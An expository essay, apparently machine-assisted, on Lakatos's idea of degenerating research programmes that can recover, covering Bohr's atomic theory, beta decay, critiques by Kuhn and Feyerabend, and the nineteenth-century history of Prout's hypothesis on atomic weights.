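# Scientific research programmes that recovered after apparent decline: Prout's hypothesis, Copernican astronomy, atomism and the wave theory of light

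## What Lakatos meant by a degenerating research programme

The Hungarian-born philosopher Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) defined a research programme as a series of theories that share core assumptions and a plan for developing them. He called a programme progressive while its successive theories predict new facts with some success, and degenerating when they explain facts only after they have been discovered. He also held that a degenerating programme may recover. He and his followers supported this view with cases from the history of science, including William Prout's hypothesis that all atoms are compounds of hydrogen, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, the atomic theory of heat and the wave theory of light.

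Lakatos was reacting to Karl Popper, whose department he joined in 1960. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that scientists should reject the theory once a well-tested observation does. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, quotes Popper's bluntest statement of the rule, in which he regarded a falsification that others can test "as final (provided it is well tested)". Popper also wrote, in 1940, that some stubbornness is useful, because scientists who give up a theory too early never find out how strong it is. But his rule leaves little room for this, and scientists who broke it often did well.

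Lakatos's standard example was the planet Mercury. Its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the sun, moves round slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. Urbain Le Verrier found the discrepancy in 1859. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* recounts that astronomers then spent decades searching for an unseen planet, Vulcan, or modifying the law of gravitation, without success. They did not give up Newton's theory until Einstein had a better one in 1915. Popper's rule would have required them to discard the best theory in physics without a replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) reports that Lakatos thought they were right to wait, even though Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

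### The parts of a programme

To predict where Mars will be tonight from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation, an astronomer also needs the masses and positions of the planets, a theory of the telescope, and the assumption that nothing else is disturbing the orbit. If the prediction fails, the astronomer can infer only that at least one of the laws or other assumptions is false, and still has to choose which to change.

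According to Lakatos, the supporters of a research programme decide in advance which assumptions to keep when predictions fail. These assumptions are the hard core (H). The auxiliary assumptions they change instead are the protective belt (A). An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with the current version of the programme, and supporters respond to it by changing the belt.

They change it according to the programme's positive heuristic, a plan for which models to build next and how to deal with expected difficulties. Lakatos illustrates this with Newton's work on the planets in his 1970 essay "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (*The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, *Philosophical Papers*, volume 1, 1978, page 50). Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed, point-like sun. A fixed sun violated his own third law, so he let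 both bodies revolve round their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, at first without any attraction between them, replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and finally let the planets pull on one another. No observation prompted the early steps. Newton knew that each model was false and roughly what would replace it, which is why Lakatos thought the "refutation" of any one model unimportant.

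Critics have doubted that real programmes divide up this neatly. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, follows the philosopher Alan Musgrave in denying that Newton's supporters all made the laws irrefutable by decision. Allan suggests that they kept the inverse-square law because it made geometrical sense, and changing it would have made gravity harder to understand. Allan also discusses a complaint by Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, that historians have no clear rules for identifying a programme's hard core and plan. Lakatos partly conceded this, writing on page 119 that the content of a programme is often visible only with hindsight, and that Prout never stated the "Proutian programme". The concession matters because one of Lakatos's tests for degeneration is whether a change followed from the plan.

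### Progress, and how often it must come

Suppose that supporters of a programme put forward a series of theories, each changing the belt to deal with some anomaly. On pages 33 and 34 Lakatos calls the series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that its predecessor did not, preferably one that the predecessor made improbable or ruled out. The series is also empirically progressive if observation confirms some of those extra predictions. He calls a series progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating if it fails either one.

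Read literally, this is severe, because a single version whose new predictions all failed would make the series degenerating. Lakatos relaxes it on page 49. Every version must still predict something new, but the new predictions need to be confirmed only "intermittently". He treated the two requirements differently because anyone can check whether a theory makes additional predictions by working out its consequences, while testing them may take an indefinite time. Early versions may describe only idealised cases, such as planets without size, and it can take decades of mathematics to derive anything from them that an experimenter could measure.

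The observations may also be wrong. In September 1694 Newton visited John Flamsteed, the Astronomer Royal, told him that some of his data contradicted Newton's theory of the moon, and explained how to reinterpret them. Newton also taught Flamsteed a better theory of how the atmosphere bends light, and Flamsteed corrected his figures. If Newton had treated the original figures as final, he would have abandoned a sound line of research because of errors in Flamsteed's data.

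Relaxing the standard makes it vague. Lakatos never says how long a programme may go between confirmations, and on page 113 he admits that it is very difficult to decide when one has "degenerated hopelessly". Whether a poor record is a reason to stop working on a programme is a separate question.

### Degeneration and the three kinds of ad hoc change

Lakatos gives his fullest definition of degeneration on page 112, in the essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions". A programme degenerates while its theories lag behind the facts, so that its supporters can only explain discoveries after they have been made by chance or through a rival programme. His favourite example was Marxism. Its supporters had predicted that the first socialist revolution would occur in the most industrially developed society. When it occurred in Russia, they found an explanation, but Lakatos complained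 that such explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

The changes that mark a degenerating programme are ad hoc, and Lakatos distinguishes three ways in which a change can be so.

- It may predict nothing new. Galileo held that the natural motion of bodies on earth is circular. According to Lakatos this ruled out nothing that Aristotle's physics and Copernicus's astronomy had not already ruled out between them.

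- It may predict new things, none of which observation confirms. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed that energy and momentum stay constant only on average over many atomic events, and not in each one. The theory was bold and testable, and experiments contradicted all its new predictions.

- It may predict new things successfully and yet have no connection with the programme's plan. In 1900 Max Planck found a formula for the radiation from a hot body that fitted the latest measurements. Planck himself was dissatisfied with it, and later wrote that it had the standing of "a law disclosed by a lucky intuition".

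Many philosophers would call the third kind of ad hoc change a plain success. Lakatos objected to it because a series of lucky patches, each unrelated to the last, gives nobody any idea of what to try next. Planck's formula shows why a quick verdict is difficult, since a change can be ad hoc when someone makes it and respectable a few years later. Planck began working on a physical interpretation the same day he produced the formula, and the attempt founded quantum theory, within which the formula had a proper explanation.

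### When an old fact counts as new

Whether a programme counts as degenerating depends on what makes a predicted fact new. Lakatos first used temporal novelty, meaning that a fact is new if nobody knew it when the prediction was made. The return of Halley's comet was new in this sense, and so was the bending of starlight by the sun, which Einstein's theory implied before astronomers had measured it.

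On the temporal standard, Einstein's programme gets no credit for giving the correct motion of Mercury's perihelion in 1915, because astronomers had known about the anomaly for more than fifty years. This is hard to accept. Lakatos traces an older objection to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes, who held that the support a fact gives a theory should depend on the theory and the fact, not on when each appeared. In a note on page 66, he recognises that by his own standard the same theories and the same evidence can make a progressive series or a degenerating one, depending on the order in which they appeared.

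In 1973 Elie Zahar, a philosopher working with Lakatos's ideas, proposed a different standard, now usually called use-novelty. A fact is novel if the theory yields it without having been adjusted to fit it, even if the fact was long known. Lakatos adopted this standard in the volume's essay on Copernicus. By this standard, Mercury's orbit strongly supports Einstein's theory because it "played no role whatsoever" in the theory's original design (p. 185).

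That is historically wrong. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, describe about fifty pages of calculations, most of them from June 1913, in which Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tried to derive Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, reports that Einstein first got 1,821 seconds of arc per century. The earlier equations actually give 18 seconds, and the anomaly was 43. In 1915 Einstein replaced those equations with ones that keep the same form in every system of coordinates, and on 18 November he announced that the new equations gave 43. *The special relativistic equivalence principle* cites letters from around the end of that year in which Einstein gives the old theory's shortfall on Mercury as one reason he had kept searching.

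So Einstein had Mercury in mind, and it helped to discredit the theory's predecessor, but this does not show that he fitted the new theory to Mercury. The new equations contained no number that he could tune to produce 43, and he remarked that the result came "without any special hypothesis". The perihelion therefore still counts as use-novel on the definition given above, which requires only that nobody adjusted the theory to fit the fact, though not on Lakatos's own stronger wording. The weaker definition seems better, but it does not account for a scientist who uses a known fact to choose between several theories without adjusting any of them. To settle such cases, a historian needs to know how the theory was developed. Einstein's scratch calculations surfaced only in the 1980s, and there may be no such papers for older episodes.

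### Bohr's programme, 1913 to 1925

Lakatos's most detailed account of a programme that rose and then degenerated concerns Bohr's theory of the atom. The account is a rational reconstruction, which retells history as it would have gone if the participants had followed a given theory of scientific method. Lakatos warned readers to take some of its statements with "tons" of salt.

Ernest Rutherford had pictured the atom as a small planetary system, with electrons orbiting a nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, such electrons should radiate energy continuously and the atom should collapse. In 1913 Bohr proposed setting this conflict aside. In his theory an electron can occupy only orbits in which its angular momentum is a whole multiple of h/2π, where h is Planck's constant. It radiates only when it passes from one orbit to another, and the energy it loses, E, determines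 the frequency of the light, ν, through E = hν. These postulates formed the hard core. The plan was to start with hydrogen and circular orbits, go on to elliptical ones, and work up to complicated atoms and molecules.

For hydrogen, the postulates give the wavelengths λ of the emitted light as 1/λ = R(1/a² − 1/b²), where a and b are whole numbers, b is larger than a, and R is a constant that the theory also gives. Spectroscopists already knew the lines with a = 2, which Johann Balmer had described in 1885, and those with a = 3. The formula implied further series, and Lakatos dates the discovery of those for a = 1, 4 and 5 to 1914, 1922 and 1924. These series were new in the temporal sense. Lakatos argues that Balmer's lines, though already known, were use-novel, because Bohr was trying to explain why atoms are stable and had not heard of Balmer's formula when he wrote the first version of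 his paper. This does not settle how much the formula influenced the version he published.

Bohr's programme handled one early difficulty as Lakatos thought a programme should. Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in starlight in 1896, and Alfred Fowler later produced it in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Both attributed the series to hydrogen, but Bohr's formula for hydrogen did not allow it. Bohr attributed the lines to helium that had lost one electron. The helium nucleus has twice the charge of the hydrogen nucleus, which multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by four, and 4R(1/4² − 1/b²) equals R(1/2² − 1/(b/2)²). The helium lines therefore look like Balmer's series with half-integers allowed. Bohr predicted that they would appear in a tube of helium and chlorine with no hydrogen in it, and they did.

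Fowler then pointed out that the measured wavelengths differed slightly from Bohr's predictions. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as fixed, although the electron and nucleus both circle their common centre of gravity. Correcting for this changes the ratio between the helium and hydrogen values by about 0.04 per cent, and Fowler accepted the correction. Newton had taken the same step with the sun, and it was part of Bohr's plan from the start.

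Arnold Sommerfeld carried out the next stage in 1915 and 1916. By combining elliptical orbits with Einstein's mechanics, he explained why some hydrogen lines are double, as Albert Michelson had observed in 1891. Lakatos counts this as a triumph. *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions* (2024) reproduces a 1956 letter in which Erwin Schrödinger said that Sommerfeld's derivation gave the right result only by luck. Physicists had no sound derivation until Paul Dirac's theory of 1928. Lakatos's definitions concern predictions, not truth, so Schrödinger's point does not count against them, but it is a reason for caution about what a progressive record proves.

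By the early 1920s Bohr's programme was in trouble. In his theory, a molecule of two atoms rotating like a dumb-bell with angular momentum m times h/2π has rotational energy proportional to m². The frequencies of the light it emits should then be proportional to the differences between successive squares: 1, 3, 5 and so on. The observed spectra did not agree. Bohr's followers replaced m² with m(m+1), whose successive differences are 2, 4, 6. This keeps the spacing of the lines but shifts the pattern by half a step. The new expression fitted, but nothing in the theory of orbits led to it. Lakatos calls it "sadly ad hoc" without saying which kind he means. The third kind fits best, since the expression did have consequences for other lines and its fault was that it came from the data alone.

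The spectra of sodium and the other alkali metals contain pairs of lines. In 1924 Alfred Landé accounted for them with a special splitting rule, which Lakatos also classes as ad hoc. In the same year Wolfgang Pauli attributed half-integer quantum numbers like Landé's to a "classically not describable two-valuedness" of the electron, as quoted in *Spin* (2008). In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed that the electron spins. If it literally spun, points on its surface would have to move faster than light. Ralph Kronig had already thought of electron spin but kept the idea to himself because he considered it inadmissible.

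Lakatos takes these patches and inconsistencies as marks of the degenerating phase, and he may well be right about the programme as a whole. But his treatment of spin supports Feyerabend's complaint. On page 68 he treats spin as part of the decline. In another essay, on page 119, he says that historians should include it in Bohr's programme of 1913, although Bohr may not have thought of it, because it fits the original outline so naturally. The successes also continued after the patches began. Pauli's exclusion principle, which reorganised the theory of the periodic table and predicted facts then unknown, dates from early 1925.

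A rival programme ended Bohr's. In 1924 Louis de Broglie proposed that electrons behave as waves with a wavelength of h divided by their momentum. If a circular orbit must hold a whole number of wavelengths, Bohr's condition on angular momentum follows directly, so it no longer had to be postulated. De Broglie's idea also predicted that a crystal would diffract electrons, which Clinton Davisson and Lester Germer demonstrated. In the developed theory, wave mechanics, the expression m(m+1) follows from the equations. In Lakatos's terms, wave mechanics superseded Bohr's programme because it explained what Bohr's programme had explained and also predicted confirmed facts that Bohr's programme did not.

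### What a recovery requires

Lakatos sets out the conditions for a "comeback" on pages 71 and 72. A defeated programme must produce a new version with more content than the last, and some of that new content must be confirmed. Any number of failed versions can come first, and Lakatos sets no time limit. The programme does not have to supersede its rival and can recover while still behind it.

The conditions apply only to a programme that had been degenerating, which is different from being dormant. An idea is dormant when almost nobody is working on it, whatever its record. A neglected idea that people later took up successfully may never have had a poor record to recover from.

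A recovery also requires that the same programme come back, and Lakatos's definitions are weakest on what makes it the same. He says on page 51 that a "creative shift" in the positive heuristic can revive a degenerating programme, and gives as examples Pauli's contribution to Bohr's programme and Frederick Soddy's to Prout's. But he also calls a change ad hoc, in his third sense, if the heuristic did not already contain it. The difference seems to be whether the change gives people a new line of work, which they can find out only by waiting. The hard core is a better test of identity, since a programme keeps it by definition, but part of a hard core can survive without the rest. Wave mechanics kept Bohr's stationary states and his rule for the frequency of light, but dropped the orbits. Lakatos counted that as a defeat for Bohr's programme, but a historian who put only the two ideas that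 survived in the hard core could call it a recovery.

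## The argument from programmes that recovered

Lakatos held that a poor record does not by itself justify giving up a research programme. On page 69 of *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* he writes that degeneration is no more a sufficient reason to eliminate a programme than a refutation is. A note on the next page explains that to reject a programme means to stop working on it. He does not lay out his argument step by step, but it needs three premises:

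1. Some programmes that were degenerating later recovered.
2. While they were degenerating, nothing that people could see distinguished them from degenerating programmes that never recovered.
3. If their supporters had dropped them, science would have lost the later success or had to wait longer for it.

It follows that a poor record is not a sufficient reason to stop.

This conclusion allows people to carry on with a declining programme but does not oblige them to. Some readers, including the philosopher Ian Hacking, have taken Lakatos to mean that nobody should give up a theory until there is a better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reading, because Lakatos seems to have thought that people could reasonably abandon Marxism even with no rival programme ready to replace it.

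A single genuine recovery is enough to show that programmes can recover. Showing that dropping the programme would have done any harm is harder, because other people might have reached the same result later or from another direction. However many recoveries historians find, they also have to examine the failures to show that the programmes that recovered had looked hopeless in the same way as those that really were.

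### What physicists could see in 1936

Lakatos uses an episode from nuclear physics to illustrate how hard it is to judge a programme at the time (pages 83 to 85). In beta decay, a form of radioactivity, an atomic nucleus emits an electron. Electrons from identical nuclei came out with a range of energies, so some energy seemed to be missing. Bohr was prepared, as he had been in 1924, to give up strict conservation of energy. Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried off the missing energy.

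According to Lakatos, most leading physicists of the early 1930s thought that the conservation laws failed inside the nucleus. Lise Meitner wrote in 1933 that every attempt to save them required a second process in beta decay, and that nobody had found one. Lakatos describes the conservation programme as empirically degenerating by then. Enrico Fermi then developed a theory of the neutrino, but at first it predicted nothing new. It also conflicted with the measurements on radium E, the substance that most researchers were studying, which later turned out to be a special case. In 1936 Robert Shankland reported an experiment that seemed to revive the Bohr–Kramers–Slater theory. Paul Dirac welcomed the result and made fun of the neutrino. Physicists at Bohr's institute repeated the experiment and rejected Shankland's finding, and Bohr, who had changed his mind, defended Fermi. The programmes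 based on conservation went on to make progress, while their rival made none.

Lakatos says that nobody in 1936 could have detected any serious sign of progress in Fermi's theory, but his own account includes one for the wider programme. Pauli's idea implied that the electrons' energies should have a sharp upper limit, which was an open question at the time, and by 1934 experiments supported it. By Lakatos's definition this was a confirmed new prediction, so a careful physicist in 1936 did have some evidence that the wider programme was progressing.

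Lakatos also allows that struggling programmes differ visibly. On page 72 he describes an old programme whose supporters keep producing versions with new content, although no experiment has confirmed them. He contrasts these supporters with others who merely explain away their rival's successes, a practice he calls unscientific. Only supporters who still make risky predictions can have one succeed.

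The claim that no visible sign distinguished the programmes is therefore probably too strong. The weaker claim that the visible signs were not decisive is easier to defend, and it is enough for Lakatos's conclusion, since a sufficient reason to stop would have to be decisive. But it does not settle how many people should continue, which depends partly on how often such programmes recover.

### What Lakatos permits and forbids

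Lakatos gives his practical rule on page 117 of *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, in the essay "History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions". A scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, but may not deny the programme's poor record. Lakatos writes that it is rational to play a risky game but irrational "to deceive oneself about the risk". On page 113 he asks scientists to record the scores of rival programmes and display them publicly at all times.

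He adds, however, that people can for the most part pursue such programmes only in private. He says journal editors should refuse their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. He expects the papers to contain little except restatements of the old position and changes of wording to absorb contrary evidence. In a footnote he concedes that people may dispute these decisions, that editors and funders will need common sense, and that appeals must be possible.

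Lakatos's reason for rejecting papers applies only to those that restate a programme's position or patch it to fit contrary evidence. It gives an editor no grounds for rejecting a paper that makes a new, testable prediction, and a programme cannot recover without such predictions. He gives no separate reason for refusing money. A theorist with a university post could continue without a grant, but an experimental programme that needs a laboratory would end, and even the theorist needs somebody to pay for the tests. If funders had always refused money to degenerating programmes, as Lakatos recommends, they might have prevented some of the recoveries his argument relies on.

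Funders would also have to rely on appraisals that may not last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a paper that Peter Urbach published in 1974, with Lakatos's active help, about two programmes for explaining why groups differ in average IQ scores. One looked for environmental causes and the other for hereditary ones, and Urbach judged that the environmental programme was degenerating compared with its rival. In 1987 James Flynn reported very large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. According to the encyclopedia, this put the environmental programme in the lead. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict would have stopped funding that programme before Flynn's evidence appeared.

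### The time-limit objection

*Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, includes a reply to Lakatos by the American historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn wrote that Lakatos must supply criteria that scientists can use at the time to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one. Otherwise, "he has told us nothing at all". Lakatos quoted this remark and answered that he did supply them.

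The quotation describes only one of the two ways Kuhn thought Lakatos could be read, and Kuhn thought the other was probably right. On that other reading, Lakatos obliges scientists to decide whether their programme is progressing and to act on the answer, but he gives them no test and leaves the answer to their judgement. Kuhn thought this obligation could shape a science profoundly, because a group whose members never felt it would behave quite differently.

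Feyerabend's version of the objection is harder to answer. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he argued that Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they come with a time limit. Without one, nobody knows when to apply them, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is open to Lakatos's own argument against Popper, that a theory might do well after an apparent refutation. If Lakatos had allowed twenty years without a confirmed new prediction, a critic could reply that a programme might recover in its twenty-first year. Feyerabend asked, "If you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that Lakatos was keeping the standards only as a "verbal ornament".

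Lakatos replied that Kuhn and Feyerabend had confused appraising a programme with advising scientists what to do. He had drawn this distinction earlier in the essay (p. 103). In the seventeenth century people hoped that a theory of method would give scientists a book of rules for solving problems, but modern theories of method, he says, contain only rules for judging existing theories. He compares this to the difference between calling something good and saying that somebody ought to do it.

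Feyerabend attacked this reply in a book that he and Lakatos had planned to write together. Feyerabend (1993), in *Against Method*, recalls that Lakatos suggested the book at a party in 1970 and promised to write a response. Lakatos died in February 1974, and Feyerabend published his own half alone. The attack is in chapter 16 of the 1975 edition, from which *Feyerabend 16* (2018) reproduces long passages. Feyerabend called Lakatos's philosophy "an anarchism in disguise", arguing that if a scientist may either leave a degenerating programme or stay with it, then every choice is compatible with the standards and reason has no influence on what scientists do.

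The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Lakatos's position to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest them. Feyerabend sent Lakatos successive drafts of the argument over six years. The encyclopedia reports finding no developed answer in Lakatos's surviving letters and treats the problem as still open.

Feyerabend has a good case against what Lakatos wrote. Lakatos says that foundations should refuse money, which is advice, in the paragraph after he distinguishes appraisal from advice. But an appraisal can leave a choice open and still be relevant to it. If a doctor tells a patient that an operation succeeds one time in ten, the patient still has to decide whether to have it, but the figure matters to the decision. A programme's record could matter in the same way if people knew how often programmes with similar records recover, but Lakatos's definitions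 don't include that rate.

In the same chapter, Feyerabend also argued that if it is unwise to reject a faulty new theory because it may improve, it is equally unwise to reject a declining programme, because that may improve too. But scientists have hardly begun to test a new theory, while a declining programme has had chances to succeed and has not succeeded. This is a reason to expect less of the declining programme, though it does not prove that it will fail again.

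Feyerabend goes further in the introduction to the Chinese edition of his book. He argues that people can judge scientific achievements only after the event, so there is no special way to weigh scientific promises, and scientists' only advantage over anyone else in doing so is that they know more details. Recoveries show only that a bad record sometimes misleads. It could still be a fair guide most of the time, so recoveries do not support such a strong view.

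The lack of a time limit matters less for a whole field than for one scientist. A scientist who works on only one programme must either stay or leave, and any date for leaving will be somewhat arbitrary, but a field can reduce its effort gradually as failures accumulate. In Lakatos and Musgrave's collection, Kuhn points out that when even the most careful judgement may be wrong, it may be vital for different people to decide differently, because the group then spreads its risk. He thought it absurd to do this by calculating what fraction of the profession should work on each theory. Funders still have to divide their money, though, so they have to decide how many people should follow Feyerabend's suggestion of waiting a little longer.

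### Five conditions mistaken for degeneration

The argument concerns degenerating programmes, but people may call a programme degenerating when it is only in some other kind of difficulty, such as being young or neglected. If such a programme later succeeds, that is a reason for patience with others like it, but little reason for patience with programmes that have been tried and have failed.

Suppose some zoologists believe that a species of eel finds its way across the ocean by tasting minerals in the water. Their programme would be degenerating if tagged eels kept failing to appear where the theory predicted, and the zoologists responded by choosing a different mineral for each ocean to fit the routes they already knew. A programme in any of five other conditions could look similar to an outsider.

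A programme can have many anomalies and still be progressive. The known eel routes contradict the theory in forty places, but each year the zoologists use it to predict a route that nobody has mapped, and in most years the tagged eels turn up there. Lakatos allows scientists to list their anomalies and put them aside for as long as the programme keeps its momentum (*Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, p. 111).

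The theory is two years old. Its supporters have explained some known routes and published predictions about others, but the crossing takes three years, so the predictions are still untested, which is different from having failed. Lakatos asks scientists to shelter a new programme from an established rival for a while, provided that it would count as progressive if the rival did not exist (pp. 70–71).

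A research programme can go dormant while its predictions are still succeeding. For example, a theory's founder might retire and the students take jobs in fisheries, leaving nobody to work on it for thirty years. If the last predictions tested were correct, a later zoologist who succeeds with the theory has revived only interest in it. The case would be different if the students had left because the predictions were failing, so a historian needs to know how well the predictions had done by the time work stopped.

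Another group believes that the eels steer by the earth's magnetic field. This group has correctly predicted twenty new routes, and the mineral group has predicted five others. The mineral programme is behind its rival but still progressive. It may not remain so, for a reason Lakatos gives in a note on page 112. Every new route that the magnetic theory predicts is an anomaly for the mineral theory, and if the mineral group can explain those routes only by ad hoc changes, its programme is degenerating.

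**Being unpopular.** Most zoologists find it ridiculous that an eel could taste its way across an ocean, and they reject every grant application, although the predictions keep succeeding. Lakatos says on page 118 that scientists' beliefs, personalities and authority have no bearing on whether a programme is progressive. He also thought that a degenerating programme could be widely acclaimed for a very long time.

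### Four questions for each case

A historian can use four questions to check whether an episode supports the argument. They do not test whether the programmes that recovered looked different at the time from those that failed, because that requires comparing them with the failures.

1. Did the programme degenerate by the definition? Complaints from contemporaries are not enough to show this. The historian also has to say whether the verdict rests on temporal novelty or use-novelty.

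2. Was a rival ahead? On page 69 Lakatos says that the objective reason to reject a programme is a rival that supersedes it. Where there was no such rival, the people who stayed had nothing better to join and gave up little by staying. A recovery from behind a successful rival is stronger evidence for patience.

3. Did those who persisted produce the recovery? If outsiders did the decisive work and would have done it anyway, dropping the programme would have cost little. Supporters may still have helped indirectly, for instance by making measurements that the outsiders needed, and in that case the historian should be able to identify what they contributed.

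4. Was the thing that recovered the same programme? The safest way to find out is to take the hard core from what supporters wrote before the recovery. A historian who draws it up afterwards may include only the ideas that survived, as could happen with Bohr's programme and wave mechanics.

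## Prout's hypothesis and the measured atomic weights, 1815 to 1888

In two anonymous papers of 1815 and 1816, the British physician and chemist William Prout (1785–1850) suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and that hydrogen might be the material from which all the other elements are made. Lakatos used the later history of this idea to show that scientists can rationally continue a programme despite many anomalies. The history supports his argument about recoveries only if the programme was degenerating at some point, which depends on the measurements and on how Prout's supporters responded to them.

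### How chemists measured an atomic weight

For most of the nineteenth century, nobody could weigh a single atom. Chemists could only work out atomic weights, the weight of one element's atom relative to another's, from the amounts of the elements that combine. For example, 100 grams of silver combine with about 32.84 grams of chlorine. If silver chloride contains one atom of each, a chlorine atom weighs 0.3284 times as much as a silver atom. Further comparisons connect silver to oxygen and hydrogen. To find the atomic weight of carbon, chemists weighed a pure sample, burned it in pure oxygen and weighed the carbon dioxide, then subtracted the weight of the carbon to get the weight of the oxygen, as the biographical article *Jean Stas* describes.

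A measured atomic weight depends on the purity of the substances and on the formula assumed for the compound. Water contains about 8 grams of oxygen for each gram of hydrogen. A chemist who assumed one atom of each would give oxygen a weight of 8, while one who assumed two atoms of hydrogen to one of oxygen would give it 16. Many chemists used 8 until about 1860, and the figures below do too unless noted otherwise. Chemists later doubled the weights of oxygen, carbon, sulphur and lead, among others, but not those of hydrogen, chlorine and silver.

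Prout's whole-number rule is hard to test on heavy elements. If an atom weighs about 100 times as much as hydrogen, a measurement error of half a per cent shifts the result by half a unit, the greatest possible distance from a whole number.

### Prout's two claims

In *On the Relation between the Specific Gravities of Bodies*, Prout combined a few experiments of his own with other people's results. He set the weight of oxygen at 10, which makes hydrogen 1.25. He found that a quantity of acid that would dissolve 18.6 grains of carbonate of lime dissolved 10.45 grains of iron. Since he put carbonate of lime at 62.5, this gave iron a weight of 35.1. He changed this to 35 "for the sake of analogy", which is exactly 28 times the weight of hydrogen.

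Prout's tables show rounded weights beside the measured ones. He gave chlorine as 45, next to the 44.1 measured by the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, the leading analyst of the time. With hydrogen as 1, these are 36 and about 35.3. Prout reached 36 partly by raising the measured density of hydrogen chloride gas, on the grounds that similar experiments on oxygen and nitrogen had given results that were too low.

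*Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of early chemical writings, criticises Prout in its notes for choosing and rounding his data to fit the whole-number rule. His own experiments on phosphorus left its atomic weight uncertain by about two hydrogen weights. An error of only one per cent in one of his potassium measurements would allow any weight between 39 and 41. These data were too rough to support or refute the rule.

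The same notes adopt the historian William Brock's distinction between two claims. One is that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's, which Prout stated explicitly only in the second paper. The other is that hydrogen is the primary matter of which all the elements consist. If the elements are made of hydrogen, one would expect their weights to be whole multiples of its weight. But the idea of a primary matter could survive even if the whole-number rule failed, provided that the primary matter was lighter than hydrogen or something else affected the weights. Without some rule, though, chemists could not test the idea by measurement.

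The Belgian chemist Jean Stas later rejected the hypothesis, but in *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights* (1860) he credited it with letting Prout work out the density of hydrogen forty years before anyone measured it accurately. Prout's figure was 0.0694 times the density of air, while the measured value Prout quoted was 0.073. However, he calculated his figure from the density of ammonia and the volumes of gas that combine to form it, and then noted that oxygen was 16 times as dense as hydrogen. The success therefore supports his method of calculation more than it supports the whole-number rule.

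### The measurements from Thomson to Stas

Prout's first important supporter was his friend Thomas Thomson, a professor at Glasgow who edited the journal that printed Prout's two papers. Petrosyan (2022), in *The Pumpkin Hour in Science*, quotes Thomson's announcement in 1825 that nearly every substance he had been able to examine fully had a weight equal to a multiple of the weight of two hydrogen atoms. Berzelius accused Thomson of rounding earlier results to the nearest multiple and then adjusting them until they agreed with one another, and thought it would be kindest to forget that the work had ever appeared. *Elements and Atoms* also judges Thomson's results severely flawed, so they are poor evidence for the hypothesis, although Stas says they helped win it almost universal acceptance in England.

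In 1833 Edward Turner, working at the invitation of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, concluded that the hypothesis was not exact. Frederick Penny of Glasgow agreed in 1839. Then the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas and Stas, then his junior colleague, revised the weight of carbon, and their new value agreed entirely with Prout's. Dumas's measurements of the composition of water, published in 1843, also agreed, and two other chemists confirmed them. These were the hypothesis's best results in the period, because it had required whole numbers before careful new experiments produced them.

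Jean Charles de Marignac of Geneva had meanwhile measured the atomic weights of chlorine, silver, potassium and several other elements. Most were close enough to whole numbers for him to blame the difference on experimental error, but chlorine's was nearly 35.5. The table gives the results on one scale, with hydrogen as 1 and oxygen as 8.

| Date | Chemist | Result | Whole multiples of hydrogen? |
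|---|---|---|---|
| By 1815 | Berzelius | Chlorine 35.3, potassium 39.3 | No |
| 1815 | Prout | Chlorine 36, potassium 40 | Yes, after rounding |
| 1825 | Thomson | Nearly all weights even numbers | Yes, but unreliable |
| 1833 | Turner | Hypothesis "not exact" | No |
| 1839–40 | Dumas and Stas | Carbon 6 | Yes |
| 1842–43 | Marignac | Chlorine 35.456, silver 107.921, potassium 39.115 | Not chlorine |
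| 1857 | Dumas | Multiples of 1, ½ or ¼ | Only some elements |
| 1860 | Stas | Chlorine 35.46, silver 107.943, potassium 39.13 | No |

Stas says he began his long series of measurements with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. For years his results conflicted. Lead, for example, fitted the hypothesis when he compared it with carbon but not when he compared it with nitrogen or sulphur. By 1860 he had decided that the weights of the elements had no common divisor and that Prout's law was "a pure illusion".

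Stas's case rested on the precision of his results. In a review of the same year, *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights by J. S. Stas*, Marignac listed twelve ratios that Stas had measured beside the values that the hypothesis required, allowing chlorine to be 35.5 and lead 103.5. For every 100 parts of silver, the hypothesis required 68.981 parts of potassium chloride, but Stas had found between 69.099 and 69.107. The gap between the required value and Stas's average is about fifteen times the spread between his highest and lowest results. For the other eleven ratios, the gap is between about two and fourteen times the spread. Random errors of weighing could hardly explain such gaps, but an error that affected every repetition in the same way could.

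### Smaller units

Once chlorine's atomic weight had been measured at about 35.5, Prout's supporters could no longer hold that every atomic weight was a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Marignac proposed halving the unit. He had three values for barium, 68.55, 68.59 and 68.6, and Petrosyan quotes his remark that any chemist inclined to believe in simple relations would adopt 68.5. At the end of 1857 Dumas added a quarter-unit. He used the half-unit for chlorine, barium, manganese, nickel, cobalt and lead, and needed the quarter-unit for aluminium, zinc and strontium.

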